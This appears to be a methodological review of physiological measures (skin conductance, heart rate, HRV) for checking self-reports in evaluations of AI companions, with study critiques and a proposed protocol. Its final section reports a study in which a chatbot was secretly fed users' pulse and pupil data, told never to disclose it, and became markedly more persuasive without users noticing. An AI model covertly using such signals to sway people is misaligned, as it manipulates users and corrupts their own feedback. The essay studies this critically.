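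The experiment also tested how well the signals indicated what people felt during a conversation. After each topic, participants rated their valence and arousal, and the researchers classified each rating as high or low. The table shows how often the system's estimates matched these ratings.

| Signal | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| EDA | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| Optical pulse | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Brain activity | 64.8% | 57.1% |
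| All three combined | 69.1% | 57.3% |

EDA was almost useless for estimating valence (whether the participant felt good or bad) because it was about as accurate as random guessing, which would be right about half the time. Even with all three signals, the system's estimates of valence were wrong about 43 percent of the time.

Participants still preferred the version that made these errors, so they may have liked a moving face and kind-sounding replies regardless of how well these matched their feelings. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third version that showed equally lively expressions at random. Without one, the higher ratings are weak evidence that using physiological signals made the digital human more empathetic.

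### Is talking to a machine stressful?

In *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions*, Datar, Ferland and colleagues expected that talking to an unfamiliar voice agent would be mildly stressful. They had 21 students at the University of Minnesota talk with one for about nine minutes. The agent seemed automatic, but a person operated it behind the scenes, a method called Wizard of Oz. It asked only about the students' schedules and any stressful events they expected. The study dates from 2021, before voice assistants could hold open conversations.

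Just before this, the students had prepared and given a three-minute speech for an imaginary job interview. They wore an Empatica E4 throughout. The table gives averages for only the ten students who had rested for five minutes at the start.

| Measure | Rest | Speech | Voice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | 82.3 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| Highest EDA | 2.64 µS | 4.51 µS | 4.46 µS |

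Heart rate suggests the conversation was as calm as rest, while EDA suggests it was about as activating as the speech. None of the differences was statistically significant. Datar and colleagues concluded that users did not seem to show a stress response to the agent. In their discussion, they describe the highest EDA as lower than at rest, which contradicts these averages.

EDA may have been higher because conductance falls slowly after a stressful event and the students went straight from the speech to the agent. A nine-minute recording is also more likely to contain a high peak than a five-minute one. The evidence from heart rate is also weak. With ten people and a standard deviation of 4.31 for the change, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4.2 beats per minute to a rise of about 1.9. Datar and colleagues estimate that a significant result would require at least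 85 participants for heart rate and 28 for EDA.

They also emphasise that heart rate at rest and during the conversation correlated at 0.97, which shows that people with higher resting heart rates also had higher heart rates with the agent. The correlation would be just as high if the conversation had raised everyone's heart rate by 20 beats per minute, so it does not show that the agent left heart rate unchanged.

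The researchers could not calculate HRV reliably because the wristband delivered usable heartbeat intervals in fragments averaging only seven seconds. In surveys after the sessions, students often described the agent as robotic, friendly or polite. The paper does not compare their stress ratings with the recordings, so it does not show whether the students who felt tense were the ones whose bodies reacted.

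Equipment problems have also limited newer work. *Investigating “Another Me” digital twin technology*, a trial of a digital copy of a person as an aid to human relationships, was meant to record heart rate continuously with a smartwatch. Technical problems forced a switch to occasional pulse readings from a blood pressure monitor, so the trial had no continuous record of heart rate during the conversation.

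### Two robots

Robots have a physical presence that most AI companions lack, but physiological studies of them have the same problems of interpretation. *Robots as Mental Health Coaches* (Klęczek, Rice and Alimardani, 2024) compared Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a laptop. Students first did mental arithmetic under time pressure, which was meant to stress them. They then did a four-minute breathing exercise, guided by either Pepper's voice and gestures or text on the laptop. After exclusions for noisy signals and technical problems, 18 students remained in each group.

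Students reported about the same reduction in stress with either machine, and their opinions of the two did not differ significantly. The researchers also found no significant difference in skin conductance from the fingers, their measure of arousal (p = 0.71), or in an index of brain activity, their measure of valence (p = 0.096).

The researchers then plotted each student's arousal against valence and saw what looked like two clusters. They trained a classifier to predict each student's group from the two measures, and it was right 62 percent of the time. From this they concluded that the robot and the laptop produced different emotional responses that the questionnaires missed. They described the laptop group as closer to boredom and the robot group as either relaxed or excited.

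This is weak evidence of a difference. An accuracy of 62 percent means the classifier was right for about 22 of the 36 students, and tossing a coin would do at least as well about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the pattern in the data, which makes a chance result more likely. Even a perfect classifier would only have identified which machine each student had used, and students might respond differently to a moving robot and a laptop for reasons unrelated to how pleasant they found the exercise.

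The emotional labels are also doubtful because Klęczek and colleagues define their valence index in two contradictory ways. The index compares alpha waves, a type of brain activity, on the left and right sides of the head. The text describes subtracting the logarithm of alpha power on the left from that on the right, but the equation does the opposite. If alpha power is 4 on the left and 2 on the right, the text gives ln(2) − ln(4) ≈ −0.69 and the equation gives ln(4 ÷ 2) ≈ +0.69. The same student could therefore count as feeling bad or good, depending on which version the researchers used. The bodily measures also failed to predict how much students' reported stress changed, accounting for 1.4 percent of the variance in the robot group and 2.4 percent in the laptop group.

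A robot that does not talk produced a clearer change in heart rate. In *Tactile regulation with pocket-sized robots*, Frederiksen, Støy and Matarić (2026) gave 18 Danish schoolchildren, aged 6 to 8, a small robot that vibrates in a rhythm of three pulses, which the child tries to repeat by pressing its buttons. Each child spent two minutes playing the game and two minutes holding the robot with the game switched off, in random order. An optical sensor on the arm recorded heart rate, and a camera tracked movement.

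The children's heart rate was 3.37 beats per minute lower during the game (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 6.09), and they moved 37.6 percent less. Either moving less or concentrating on the rhythm could have slowed their hearts, so the lower heart rate does not show that the robot soothed them emotionally.

Frederiksen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop in a child's movement and the drop in their heart rate, and they suggest that the two may have partly separate causes. But a sample of 18 children is too small to rule out a substantial correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effects of movement from a more direct effect on the heart. A better comparison would be another simple task that kept the children equally still and attentive.

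The children rated their calmness on a questionnaire after the session, so the ratings don't separate the game from holding the robot. Those who rated themselves calmer had higher heart rates at the start, the opposite of what one would expect, but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested. Frederiksen and colleagues left out EDA because movement can distort it and they wanted the children to move naturally.

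### How much do these studies apply to AI companions?

Most participants in these experiments used an unfamiliar machine in a laboratory or classroom, usually for less than half an hour. None of the experiments set out to study people who already had a relationship with an AI companion. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may react less to its novelty and more to small changes in its tone, so results from first sessions are a poor guide to how long-term users react.

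The closest any study comes to testing regular users is *Conceptualizing “Noaiphobia”*, a pilot in which 18 students who used generative AI for writing every day completed a writing task with and without it. Without AI, their heart rates were higher and they rated the task as more stressful, with an average of 73 on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 28 with AI. These differences could reflect dependence on AI, but also the extra effort of writing without help. Students whose stress ratings rose most tended to have larger increases in heart rate, but the correlation of 0.44 was not statistically significant. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.75.

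Some newer research uses the signals mainly to guide what a chatbot does. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. After two of these, the experimenter told them the chatbot would monitor their pulse and pupils from then on. Such a system could become more persuasive without accurately detecting how its users feel, so its persuasiveness would not validate the signals as a measure of affect. Longer studies are also hard to interpret. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), heart rate was lower during chats with a stress-management chatbot, but the researchers did not attribute this to the chatbot.

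Several experiments found differences in bodily activation between groups, but speech, effort, movement or chance could plausibly explain many of them. None validated heart rate or EDA as a measure of how good users felt. To do that, researchers would have to show that a signal predicts reported valence in conversations with people whose data they had not used to develop the measure. When Saffaryazdi and colleagues tried something close to this, predictions from EDA were barely better than guessing.

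The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | People with bodily data, and comparison | Self-report | Bodily signals | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proctor and colleagues | 297 randomised; person, chatbot or control | Less lonely after talking with a person than with the chatbot | HRV fell in both conversations | Speech and breathing |
| *Moods, Bots, and Bodies* | 30; teacher or chatbot | Better mood with the teacher; more stress with the chatbot | Same course over time; higher cardiovascular total with the chatbot | Different resting levels, or harder thinking |
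| Loveys and colleagues | 170; emotional or neutral voice | Emotional voice seemed more caring but less supportive | Higher EDA with the emotional voice; same heart rate | No resting baseline, and a few very high values |
| Saffaryazdi and colleagues | 23; empathetic and neutral digital human | Empathetic version preferred | Higher HRV and larger EDA peaks with the empathetic version | Different amounts of speech, or unease |
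| Datar and colleagues | 21, of whom 10 had a resting baseline; rest, speech and voice agent | Agent described as robotic, friendly or polite | No significant difference from rest | Too few people, and a speech just before |
| Klęczek and colleagues | 36; Pepper or laptop | No significant difference | No significant difference in either signal; classifier 62% accurate | Chance, in an analysis chosen afterwards |
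| Frederiksen and colleagues | 18 children; robot game and inactive robot | No separate ratings for the two conditions | Heart rate 3.37 beats per minute lower during the game | Less movement and more concentration |

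## Can the signals say anything about wellbeing over weeks?

A skin conductance response lasts seconds and a chat lasts minutes, but loneliness and dependence develop over weeks. Collecting many short recordings does not solve this problem. Suppose a user's pulse falls from 80 to 74 beats per minute during a chat every evening for four weeks. Over the same weeks, the user's score on the three-item loneliness scale rises from 4 to 7 because the chats fill the hour when the user used to phone friends. All 28 recordings are consistent with relief, and that relief may even be why the user stopped phoning friends. Averaging the recordings still gives a fall of six beats per minute, which does not reveal the increase in loneliness.

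An evaluator interested in wellbeing needs a bodily measure that changes slowly. The main candidates are resting heart rate variability, heart rate at night and heart rate averaged over whole days. Averaging over long periods reduces the effect of a sigh or climbing stairs. Resting skin conductance is less promising because it was inconsistent from week to week in Jang and colleagues' ten-week study of students.

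A slow measure could still fail as a check, because it might differ between happy and unhappy people for reasons such as age or fitness but stay the same when one person's life gets better or worse.

### Resting heart rate variability

Several small studies, mostly of students, had linked higher resting HRV to cheerfulness and good mood. *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being* (Sloan, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) tested this link in 967 Americans aged 34 to 83. Participants spent a night at a research centre, ate a caffeine-free breakfast and sat for an 11-minute electrocardiogram. The researchers calculated the part of HRV that follows breathing and compared it with 29 measures of wellbeing, mood and personality.

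Heart rate variability (HRV) was not significantly related to happiness, life satisfaction, positive affect, purpose in life or good relationships with others. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, exercise, smoking and a few other factors, a difference of one standard deviation in HRV corresponded to a difference in life satisfaction of less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, even at the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval.

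Only negative affect was consistently related to HRV. People with higher HRV reported slightly less of it, but HRV accounted for just 0.6 to 1.5 percent of the variance, and the relation appeared only after the adjustments. Participants had also answered those questions, on average, more than two years before the recording. Depression and anxiety scales from the same visit as the recording showed no relation to HRV. *Resting vagally‐mediated heart rate variability in the laboratory* (Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues, 2024) also found a relation with negative affect in daily life, so the relation may be real, but it is too weak to indicate how any one person is doing.

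Results for loneliness are inconsistent. *Decreased self-reported receiving of social touch and social support predict loneliness* found no evidence that resting HRV predicted loneliness in healthy adults, though the sample may have been too small. It cites one study that found a strong relation between low HRV and loneliness in women, another that found a modest one, and three that found none.

Illness, medication and fitness can all change HRV. In Sloan and colleagues' sample, 22 percent of people took a drug that weakens parasympathetic activity, 14 percent took one that strengthens it, and 14 percent had heart trouble. *The Complex Construct of Wellbeing and the Role of Vagal Function* describes a study of more than 8 million Fitbit users in which young people who took 12,000 to 13,000 steps a day had 21 to 23 percent higher breathing-linked HRV than those who took 5,000 to 6,000.

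Exercise could also make HRV and wellbeing correlate without either affecting the other. Murakami, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Rate Variability*, studied 49 young adults and found that HRV was related both to regular physical activity and to eudaimonic wellbeing. A user who joins a running club may see their HRV rise because of the running and their wellbeing improve because of the time spent with other people. If the user started talking to an AI companion in the same month, an evaluator could credit the companion with both improvements.

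Few studies test whether physiological signals change when wellbeing does. *Slower respiration rate is associated with higher self-reported well-being after wellness training* tested this in a randomised trial comparing mindfulness training, another wellness programme and a waiting list. Changes in participants' heart rates were unrelated to changes in their distress or psychological wellbeing. Before the training, people with higher heart rate variability had reported better wellbeing, so a signal can correlate with wellbeing across people even when there is no evidence that it changes as one person's wellbeing improves.

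### Depression and heart rate at night

The evidence is stronger for depression, a more severe state than ordinary low wellbeing. *A meta-analysis of heart rate variability in major depression* (Koch, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2019) combined 21 studies that compared 2,250 depressed patients with 1,982 healthy people. It excluded patients who took antidepressants or heart drugs, because researchers disagree about how much antidepressants contribute to low HRV. RMSSD was 0.46 standard deviations lower in the depressed patients, a small to moderate difference.

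If RMSSD is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower value than a randomly chosen healthy person about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. Koch and colleagues also emphasize that low HRV is not specific to depression, since it accompanies many stressful states, illnesses and medicines.

Night-time recordings avoid speech and most movement. In *Twenty-Four-Hour Heart Rate Is a Trait but Not State Marker for Depression*, a small trial of the drug ketamine, heart rate between 2 and 3 a.m. distinguished depressed patients from healthy people with 90.6 percent accuracy. However, the trial could not confirm that heart rate indicated patients' current state after a single infusion. A signal that identifies people with depression but does not change as they recover could not show whether a companion had helped them.

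Siddi, Bailon and colleagues (2023), in *The usability of daytime and night-time heart rate dynamics as digital biomarkers*, examined changes within each person over time. Their 510 participants, in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, had a history of recurrent depression and wore a Fitbit for up to two years. Every two weeks, they completed a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The researchers compared each score with heart rate over the previous week.

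The table shows two analyses of the same data. The middle column pools everyone's readings. The last column gives the difference in a person's depression score when their heart measure was one standard deviation above their own average.

| Measure over the week | Correlation with depression, everyone pooled | Difference in score within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate at night | 0.21 | +0.09 points |
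| Resting heart rate by day | 0.17 | −0.14 points |
| Average heart rate, day and night | 0.13 | −0.18 points |
| Spread of heart rate, day and night | −0.21 | −0.34 points |

On both daytime averages, people with faster heart rates tended to be more depressed than other people, but a given person's heart rate tended to be slower in weeks when that person was more depressed. Siddi and colleagues suggest that people may spend more time on passive activities, such as watching television, when they are more depressed. An evaluator who sees a user's daily heart rate fall could therefore mistake withdrawal for growing calm.

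Night-time heart rate is the best of these candidates because its association had the same direction in both analyses. But the difference was 0.09 points on a 24-point scale, which is far too small to detect in one user. Poor sleep may also explain the association, because people's hearts beat faster when they lie awake than when they sleep. If so, it would be simpler to ask users how they slept.

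Physical activity is an even bigger problem for daily averages. When Hachenberger and colleagues recorded electrocardiograms for a week, heart rate had a standardised relation of 0.56 with physical activity and only 0.14 with positive affect. The 0.14 is adjusted for posture and type of activity. Heart rate variability had no relation to negative affect.

More complex measures have not removed these limits. *Digital Biomarkers for Depression Screening With Wearable Devices* found that working adults with more depressive symptoms had more variable heart rates between 4 and 6 a.m., after accounting for sleep quality and loneliness. But the wearable data had limited ability to detect depression in the whole sample.

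Severe mood changes may be easier to detect, but their direction is still ambiguous. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes one study in which HRV was higher during mania than during depression or normal mood. In another, HRV rose as patients recovered from either depression or mania. A rise could therefore accompany recovery or the start of a manic episode.

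### A four-week trial with a smart ring

*MEM-STRESS* comes closest so far to testing bodily signals with a supportive chatbot over several weeks. It followed 60 adults from a university community in two groups of 30. Every second day, participants wrote about a recent stressful event, rated their feelings, talked with a chatbot and rated their feelings again. They completed the Perceived Stress Scale at the start and after the 4th, 8th and 12th conversations.

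Participants in the treatment group wore an Oura Ring, which measures heart rate, sleep and activity from the finger. Software compared each person's latest day with their own earlier average and gave the chatbot a description of the differences. The chatbot could then mention a bad night's sleep or suggest a breathing exercise if the person's heart rate was raised. The control group had no rings, and their chatbot's memory contained only earlier conversations.

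Perceived stress fell by 14.2 percent in the treatment group, from 23.9 to 20.5 out of 40, and by 3.6 percent in the control group, from 22.4 to 21.6. The researchers' model estimated that stress fell by 2.3 points more with the ring data over 12 sessions, but this difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less). The fall was significant only in the treatment group, which does not show that the ring data helped because it does not test the difference between the groups.

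The groups also differed in ways other than the chatbot. The researchers did not assign people at random. Participants answered one of two flyers, one of which offered a smart ring to try, and the number of available rings also affected who joined which group. The treatment group began with higher stress, so part of its larger drop in stress may be a return to more ordinary levels. Wearing a ring for a month could also change how people sleep or think about stress, regardless of how the chatbot uses the data.

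In the control group, conversations brought relief without lasting improvement. At the start of the study, a conversation raised the pleasantness of participants' feelings by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. According to the model, this gain grew to about 1.5 points over 12 sessions, while perceived stress hardly changed. The gain grew because participants felt worse before late conversations than before early ones, but about as good afterward. An evaluator who looked only at the gains would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was getting better at comforting people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the conversations contributed to the decline in how participants felt beforehand.

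Heart rate averaged 76 beats per minute during conversations and about 80 in the hours before and after. Participants were probably sitting still while they chatted. The averages also come partly from different occasions, because the ring captured heart rate during only 107 conversations but in 290 of the hours before and after.

Daily heart rate fell slightly over the four weeks. Its correlation with session number was −0.068, which means time accounted for about half a percent of the variation in ranked heart rates. The result was statistically significant only in a test that treated 959 days from 30 people as independent, although days from the same person resemble one another. The researchers did not attribute the decline to the chatbot, and they had no heart rate data from the control group for comparison. Less walking or a change in the weather could have caused the decline. The results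 of Siddi and colleagues also give reason to doubt that a lower daily average indicates better wellbeing.

The ring's other measures were no clearer. After the first sessions, it classified more minutes as high stress and also more as high recovery, perhaps because it was still calibrating to each person's usual levels. Nearly half of the treatment group reported sensor or tracking problems.

Showing that the chatbot lowered heart rate or stress would require randomly assigning participants to groups and giving everyone a ring. One group's chatbot would receive the ring data and another's would not, to isolate the effect of the data. A third group would wear rings without chatting, to test the effect of the chatbot itself. The researchers would also have to account for activity, sleep and medication. They would need to collect stress scores at a neutral time, because participants in this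 study completed the later questionnaires straight after a conversation. If the true difference in stress scores is 2.3 points and scores vary between people as much as they did at the start, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 65 people in each for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. A difference half as large would need about 260 in each.

The design may also make it harder to check self-reported stress against the ring's data, because the treatment chatbot told participants about their own signals. One participant said that this made them understand that their stress "showed in my physical metrics". Someone who has just heard that their recovery was poor may rate their stress higher for that reason, and the rating would then not be independent of the ring's data.

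### Measuring health for its own sake

Heart measures that change slowly can still be used in an evaluation as health outcomes. Sloan and colleagues note that heart rate reliably predicts death from heart disease and from all causes, and that HRV predicts survival after a heart attack. If a companion kept users awake until 3 a.m. every night and their night-time heart rate rose, the rise would deserve attention even if every user reported being happy.

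Such a finding would not show that the users were wrong about their happiness. People can enjoy a habit that is bad for their hearts, and a lonely person can become fitter. A user who starts taking a beta-blocker may have a much lower resting heart rate within days, with no change in their friendships or satisfaction with life.

The health claim also needs its own evidence. Even if heart rate predicts illness across a population, a small change in it may not alter one person's risk, and a fall of two beats per minute over a month may disappear by the next. Evaluators who want to claim a health benefit should track heart rate for longer, along with sleep, exercise and medication, and report the result separately from loneliness and life satisfaction.

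## How should a companion evaluation use the signals to check self-report?

Recordings of a few minutes can help answer a narrow question, such as whether a companion's manner activates users more than a plainer version of the same system does. The protocol below tests this in one visit of just under two hours. The timings are suggestions, but most of the steps address problems that made earlier studies hard to interpret.

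### A protocol with three conditions

Each user spends ten minutes in each of three conditions, in random order.

| Condition | What the user reads | What the user types |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Replies in the companion's usual manner | Their own answers |
| Neutral version | Replies from the same model, with instructions to be polite and factual | Their own answers |
| Matched text | Another person's account of a similar problem, in messages of the same length | Sentences copied from the account |

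The main comparison is between the companion and the neutral version, because the user reads, thinks and types in both. Comparing the neutral version with the matched text shows how much the signals change when people discuss their own lives, even with a system that shows no warmth. For a voice companion, users would speak in both conversations and read the matched text aloud, for about the same length of time in all three conditions.

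The evaluator assigns equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders of the three conditions. Before the visit, each user lists three similarly serious problems they are willing to talk about. Software randomly assigns two to the two conversations and uses the third to choose the account for the matched text, so the most painful problem doesn't always go to the companion. Both versions of the model have the same name, screen and reply speed, and their replies should be similar in length and number of questions.

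The visit has five steps:

1. The evaluator attaches the sensors and waits 15 minutes for the electrodes to settle. Electrodes on the foot, where Stevanovic and colleagues placed them, leave both hands free for typing. A belt records breathing, and a motion sensor sits next to the electrodes. The user takes a deep breath to show whether the equipment picks up a skin conductance response.
2. The user rests for five minutes before each condition.
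3. The user completes the condition, which contains about 12 messages from the system.
4. Straight afterwards, the user rates valence and arousal. The company that runs the companion never sees these ratings.
5. After all three conditions, the user watches a replay of each one and rates how pleasant and how activated they felt when each message arrived. The replay does not show the recorded signals, because a user who saw a peak might raise their rating to match it.

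A replay lets users rate every message without interrupting the original conversation. Höfling and colleagues used a similar method with pictures, recording people's physiological responses during a first viewing and collecting their ratings during a second. But a user who watches a replay already knows how the conversation ended, and may remember an early message as less upsetting than it was. The evaluator can compare the average replay rating with the rating given right after the chat. If the two differ greatly, the replay has probably changed how the user judges the conversation.

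Before collecting any data, the evaluator publishes the predictions, the scoring rules and the grounds for excluding a recording. For a lively companion, the main prediction might be that users report more arousal than with the neutral version and have larger skin conductance responses to its messages. For a soothing companion, the evaluator might predict more pleasant ratings and make no prediction about skin conductance, since comfort often has little effect on it. The plan should also state how changes in skin conductance will be interpreted, so that the evaluator cannot present both a rise and a fall as a success. For example, it can interpret a larger response only as bodily activation.

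### Scoring each message

To link responses to messages, the evaluator needs short messages and a fixed measurement window after each one. Höfling and colleagues found no difference in skin conductance between emotional and neutral pictures until the fourth second after a picture appeared, and people take longer to read a message than to recognise a picture. A window from 1 to 7 seconds after the message appears would be reasonable. The reply box stays locked until the window closes so that typing does not disturb the recording. This makes the chat a little less natural, but the effect is the same in every condition.

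Some windows will contain a response by chance. Stevanovic and colleagues' participants averaged 2.76 responses per minute during conversation. If responses came at random at that rate, the share of six-second windows with at least one would be

1 − e^(−2.76 × 6 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.24

so about a quarter of messages would seem to have caused a response even if none had. The size of a response after one message is therefore much less informative than the difference between conditions over many messages.

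The evaluator scores each window in microsiemens, recording zero if no skin conductance response begins in it. Heart rate has to be measured over longer periods, so the evaluator averages it over each ten-minute condition. The evaluator can safely compare heart rate variability between conditions only if users breathed and spoke in much the same way in each.

### Separating differences within and between people

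A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates effects shared by everyone while allowing people to differ. For each message, the evaluator could use

*y* = *a* + *W*(*r* − *R*) + *B*(*R* − *G*) + *Cc* + *Tt* + *Mm* + *Dd* + *u* + *w*(*r* − *R*) + *s* + *e*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y* | Size of the skin conductance response after the message, in µS |
| *r* | The user's replay rating of arousal for that message |
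| *R* | That user's average rating over all messages |
| *G* | The average of *R* over all users |
| *c*, *t* | *c* is 1 for the companion and *t* is 1 for the matched text; otherwise each is 0 |
| *m*, *d* | Movement and depth of breathing in the window, compared with the user's own average |
| *a* | The expected response to the neutral version for a user with average ratings, movement and breathing |
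| *W* | The average change in response when a user's rating is one point above that user's own average |
| *B* | The difference in response between users whose average ratings differ by one point |
| *C*, *T* | How much responses to the companion and to the text differ from responses to the neutral version |
| *M*, *D* | The effects of movement and breathing |
| *u* | How much larger or smaller this user's responses usually are |
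| *w* | How much this user's own slope differs from *W* |
| *s* | A shift shared by all of one user's messages in one condition, for example because the topic was painful |
| *e* | Whatever is left over for that message |

*W* is the number to use for checking self-report because it shows whether a user's responses are larger when that user reports more arousal. *B* can have the opposite sign. In the earlier example, each user's conductance rose with their ratings, but the user with the higher average rating had the lower average conductance, so *W* would be +1 µS per point and *B* would be −2. A model with only one slope would mix *W* and *B*.

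The term *s* accounts for the topic, mood and time of day that the 12 messages in a conversation share. Without it, the software would treat the messages as 12 independent tests, and chance differences between conversations could look like an effect of the companion's manner.

The evaluator should include the ratings in the model to test whether signal and report agree, then run the model again without them to estimate the companion's whole effect on skin conductance. If a companion excites people and the excitement raises both their ratings and their conductance, adjusting for the ratings removes the effect the evaluator is looking for. Adjusting for movement raises a similar problem, because an upset user may fidget, so the evaluator should report results with and without that adjustment. Many scores will also be zero, which this model handles poorly. A second version that predicts only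 whether a response occurred would show whether the conclusion depends on a few very large responses.

### How many people are needed?

Suppose that felt arousal and bodily activation truly correlate at 0.5 across people, and that the rating has a reliability of 0.6 and the signal a reliability of 0.7. By the formula given earlier, measurement error would reduce the correlation in the data to

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32

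The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(*r*))² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The arctanh function rescales the correlation so that its sampling error is about the same whether the correlation is weak or strong.

| Correlation in the data | People needed |
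|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.32 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

With perfect measurements, 29 people would be enough to detect the true correlation of 0.5. Measurement error raises this to 74. The 74 have to be different people, since 12 messages from each of six users give 72 pairs of numbers but only six independent users. Extra messages make *W* more precise, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be similar in other people.

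Even 74 may be too few, because comparing the companion with the neutral version means subtracting one score from the other. If each score has a reliability of 0.7 and a person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is only (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both the rating and the signal have this reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two differences would appear as 0.2, and the evaluator would need about 194 people.

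Comparing group averages is easier. With 74 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference between the companion and the neutral version extends about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The standard deviation here measures how much that difference varies between people. At the rate of loss in Peeters and colleagues' study, the evaluator would need to recruit 96 people to keep 74, which gives 16 recruits for each of the six orders.

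### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

The next table compares the companion with the neutral version. "Changed" means the average difference is clearly larger than a minimum the evaluator chose in advance. "Unchanged" means the confidence interval excludes a difference of that size. Any other result is inconclusive, as many will be in a small study.

| | Signal changed | Signal unchanged |
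|---|---|---|
| **Reported arousal changed** | If both moved in the same direction, the companion's manner probably affected both how activated users felt and their bodies. If they moved in opposite directions, look for other causes of the change in the signal. | Users felt more or less activated, without a matching bodily change. Their reports still count. |
| **Reported arousal unchanged** | Something about the companion changed bodily activation. Check effort, movement and breathing, then ask users about particular messages. | The companion's manner had no sizeable effect on activation. Users may still have felt better or worse. |

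The table uses reported arousal because neither signal can confirm a report of pleasantness. If users rate the companion as more comforting and more exciting than the neutral version, and their skin conductance is also higher with the companion, the recording supports the excitement rating but not the comfort rating.

When a signal changes but the user's reports do not, evaluators can use the signal to decide where to ask more questions. They will probably be most tempted to overinterpret this result, because it looks like hidden distress. Suppose a user who discussed a breakup reported no more arousal with the companion than with the neutral version, but had large responses to three of its messages. The evaluator could show the user those three messages and three chosen at random, without saying which are which, and ask what the user felt at each. The random messages are essential because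 people can usually find something to say about any message. If users recall being upset by 30 percent of the messages with large responses and 28 percent of the random ones, the signal probably added almost nothing. If the figures are 50 and 20 percent, the signal helped find upsetting moments that the overall rating missed, though the evidence that they were upsetting is still what users said.

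### What other measures add about valence

Höfling and colleagues compared ways of measuring valence and arousal while 43 people looked at 60 pictures. They placed electrodes over the cheek muscle used in smiling and the brow muscle used in frowning. They also filmed the participants' faces and analysed the video with FaceReader, a commercial program that scores facial expressions. The table gives the correlations with the participants' ratings.

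| Measure | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheek activity minus brow activity | 0.78 | −0.27 |
| FaceReader's valence score | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| FaceReader's arousal score | −0.48 | 0.27 |
| Skin conductance | −0.13 | 0.40 |

The program's arousal score was more closely related to unpleasantness than to arousal, so an evaluator should not assume that a score measures what its name suggests. Among the unpleasant pictures alone, the program's valence score had a correlation of −0.07 with the ratings, compared with 0.58 for the muscle recording. The score would therefore be of little use for telling a slightly awkward conversation with a companion from a painful one. The study used version 7 of the program, and newer versions may do better.

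The correlations in the table compare pictures using averages over all 43 people, so they are much higher than an evaluator should expect for one person. The average difference in muscle activity between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was at most 0.86 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the difference is normally distributed, about 81 percent of people smiled more and frowned less for the pleasant pictures, after averaging over 24 pictures of each kind. The percentage would be lower for a single message.

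Recording these muscles is also awkward. Höfling and colleagues had participants exfoliate their skin and excluded people with beards or glasses. Speaking moves the muscles around the mouth, so the method suits typed chats better than spoken ones. People also frown when they concentrate, so a frown may not mean displeasure. An evaluator might record facial muscle activity from a smaller group in the laboratory and check whether it supports the whole sample's pleasantness ratings.

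Behaviour can add evidence without electrodes. At the end of the visit, the evaluator could offer users a choice between ten more minutes with whichever version they prefer and going home early. Choosing the companion is harder to dismiss as politeness than a kind rating. It does not prove the user enjoyed the conversation, since people also return to things they find hard to resist, or stay because they feel they should.

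Conversation logs show what the companion wrote just before a skin conductance response and what the user wrote next. Two people who do not know which version of the companion produced a conversation could label each of the user's messages as pleasant, unpleasant, mixed or unclear. If a large response comes just before the user writes "that really hurt", the words indicate the valence and the recording adds little more than timing. But a user who is too loyal to give the companion a bad score may also be too loyal to complain to it, so logs and ratings can both miss an unpleasant reaction.

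None of these measures is decisive, but if the ratings, the labels and the choice at the end all favour the companion, the evaluator has good evidence that users found it more pleasant, regardless of their skin conductance.

### Why the companion must not receive the signals

A companion that can read the user's signals may behave differently, and the evaluator would then be testing a different product. In half of the conversations in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), GPT-4 Turbo received the variation in the user's heart rate and pupil size during each turn, along with resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the user's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Before learning about this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not.

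Over the whole experiment, participants' opinions also moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. Their ratings of valence and arousal did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so an evaluator who collected only those ratings would have missed the effect. Differences did appear in the logs, where about 68 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with the signals, compared with 92 percent without them. Conversations with the signals were also slightly shorter.

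The chatbot always received the data and the instructions together, so the instructions alone may have made it more assertive. A preliminary test gives some idea of what each contributed. Human judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6 percent of cases when the model had both, 15.1 percent when it had only the instructions and 2.8 percent when it had only the data. But no participant talked to a chatbot that had the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate. That comparison would show whether the data have to be accurate or whether any numbers would have the same effect. The study was also small and concerned debates rather than companionship.

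Whatever the cause, if a companion becomes more persuasive when it can read a user's pulse, it might also persuade the user that the conversation went well. The rating and the signal would then no longer be independent evidence, because the signal would have helped produce the rating.

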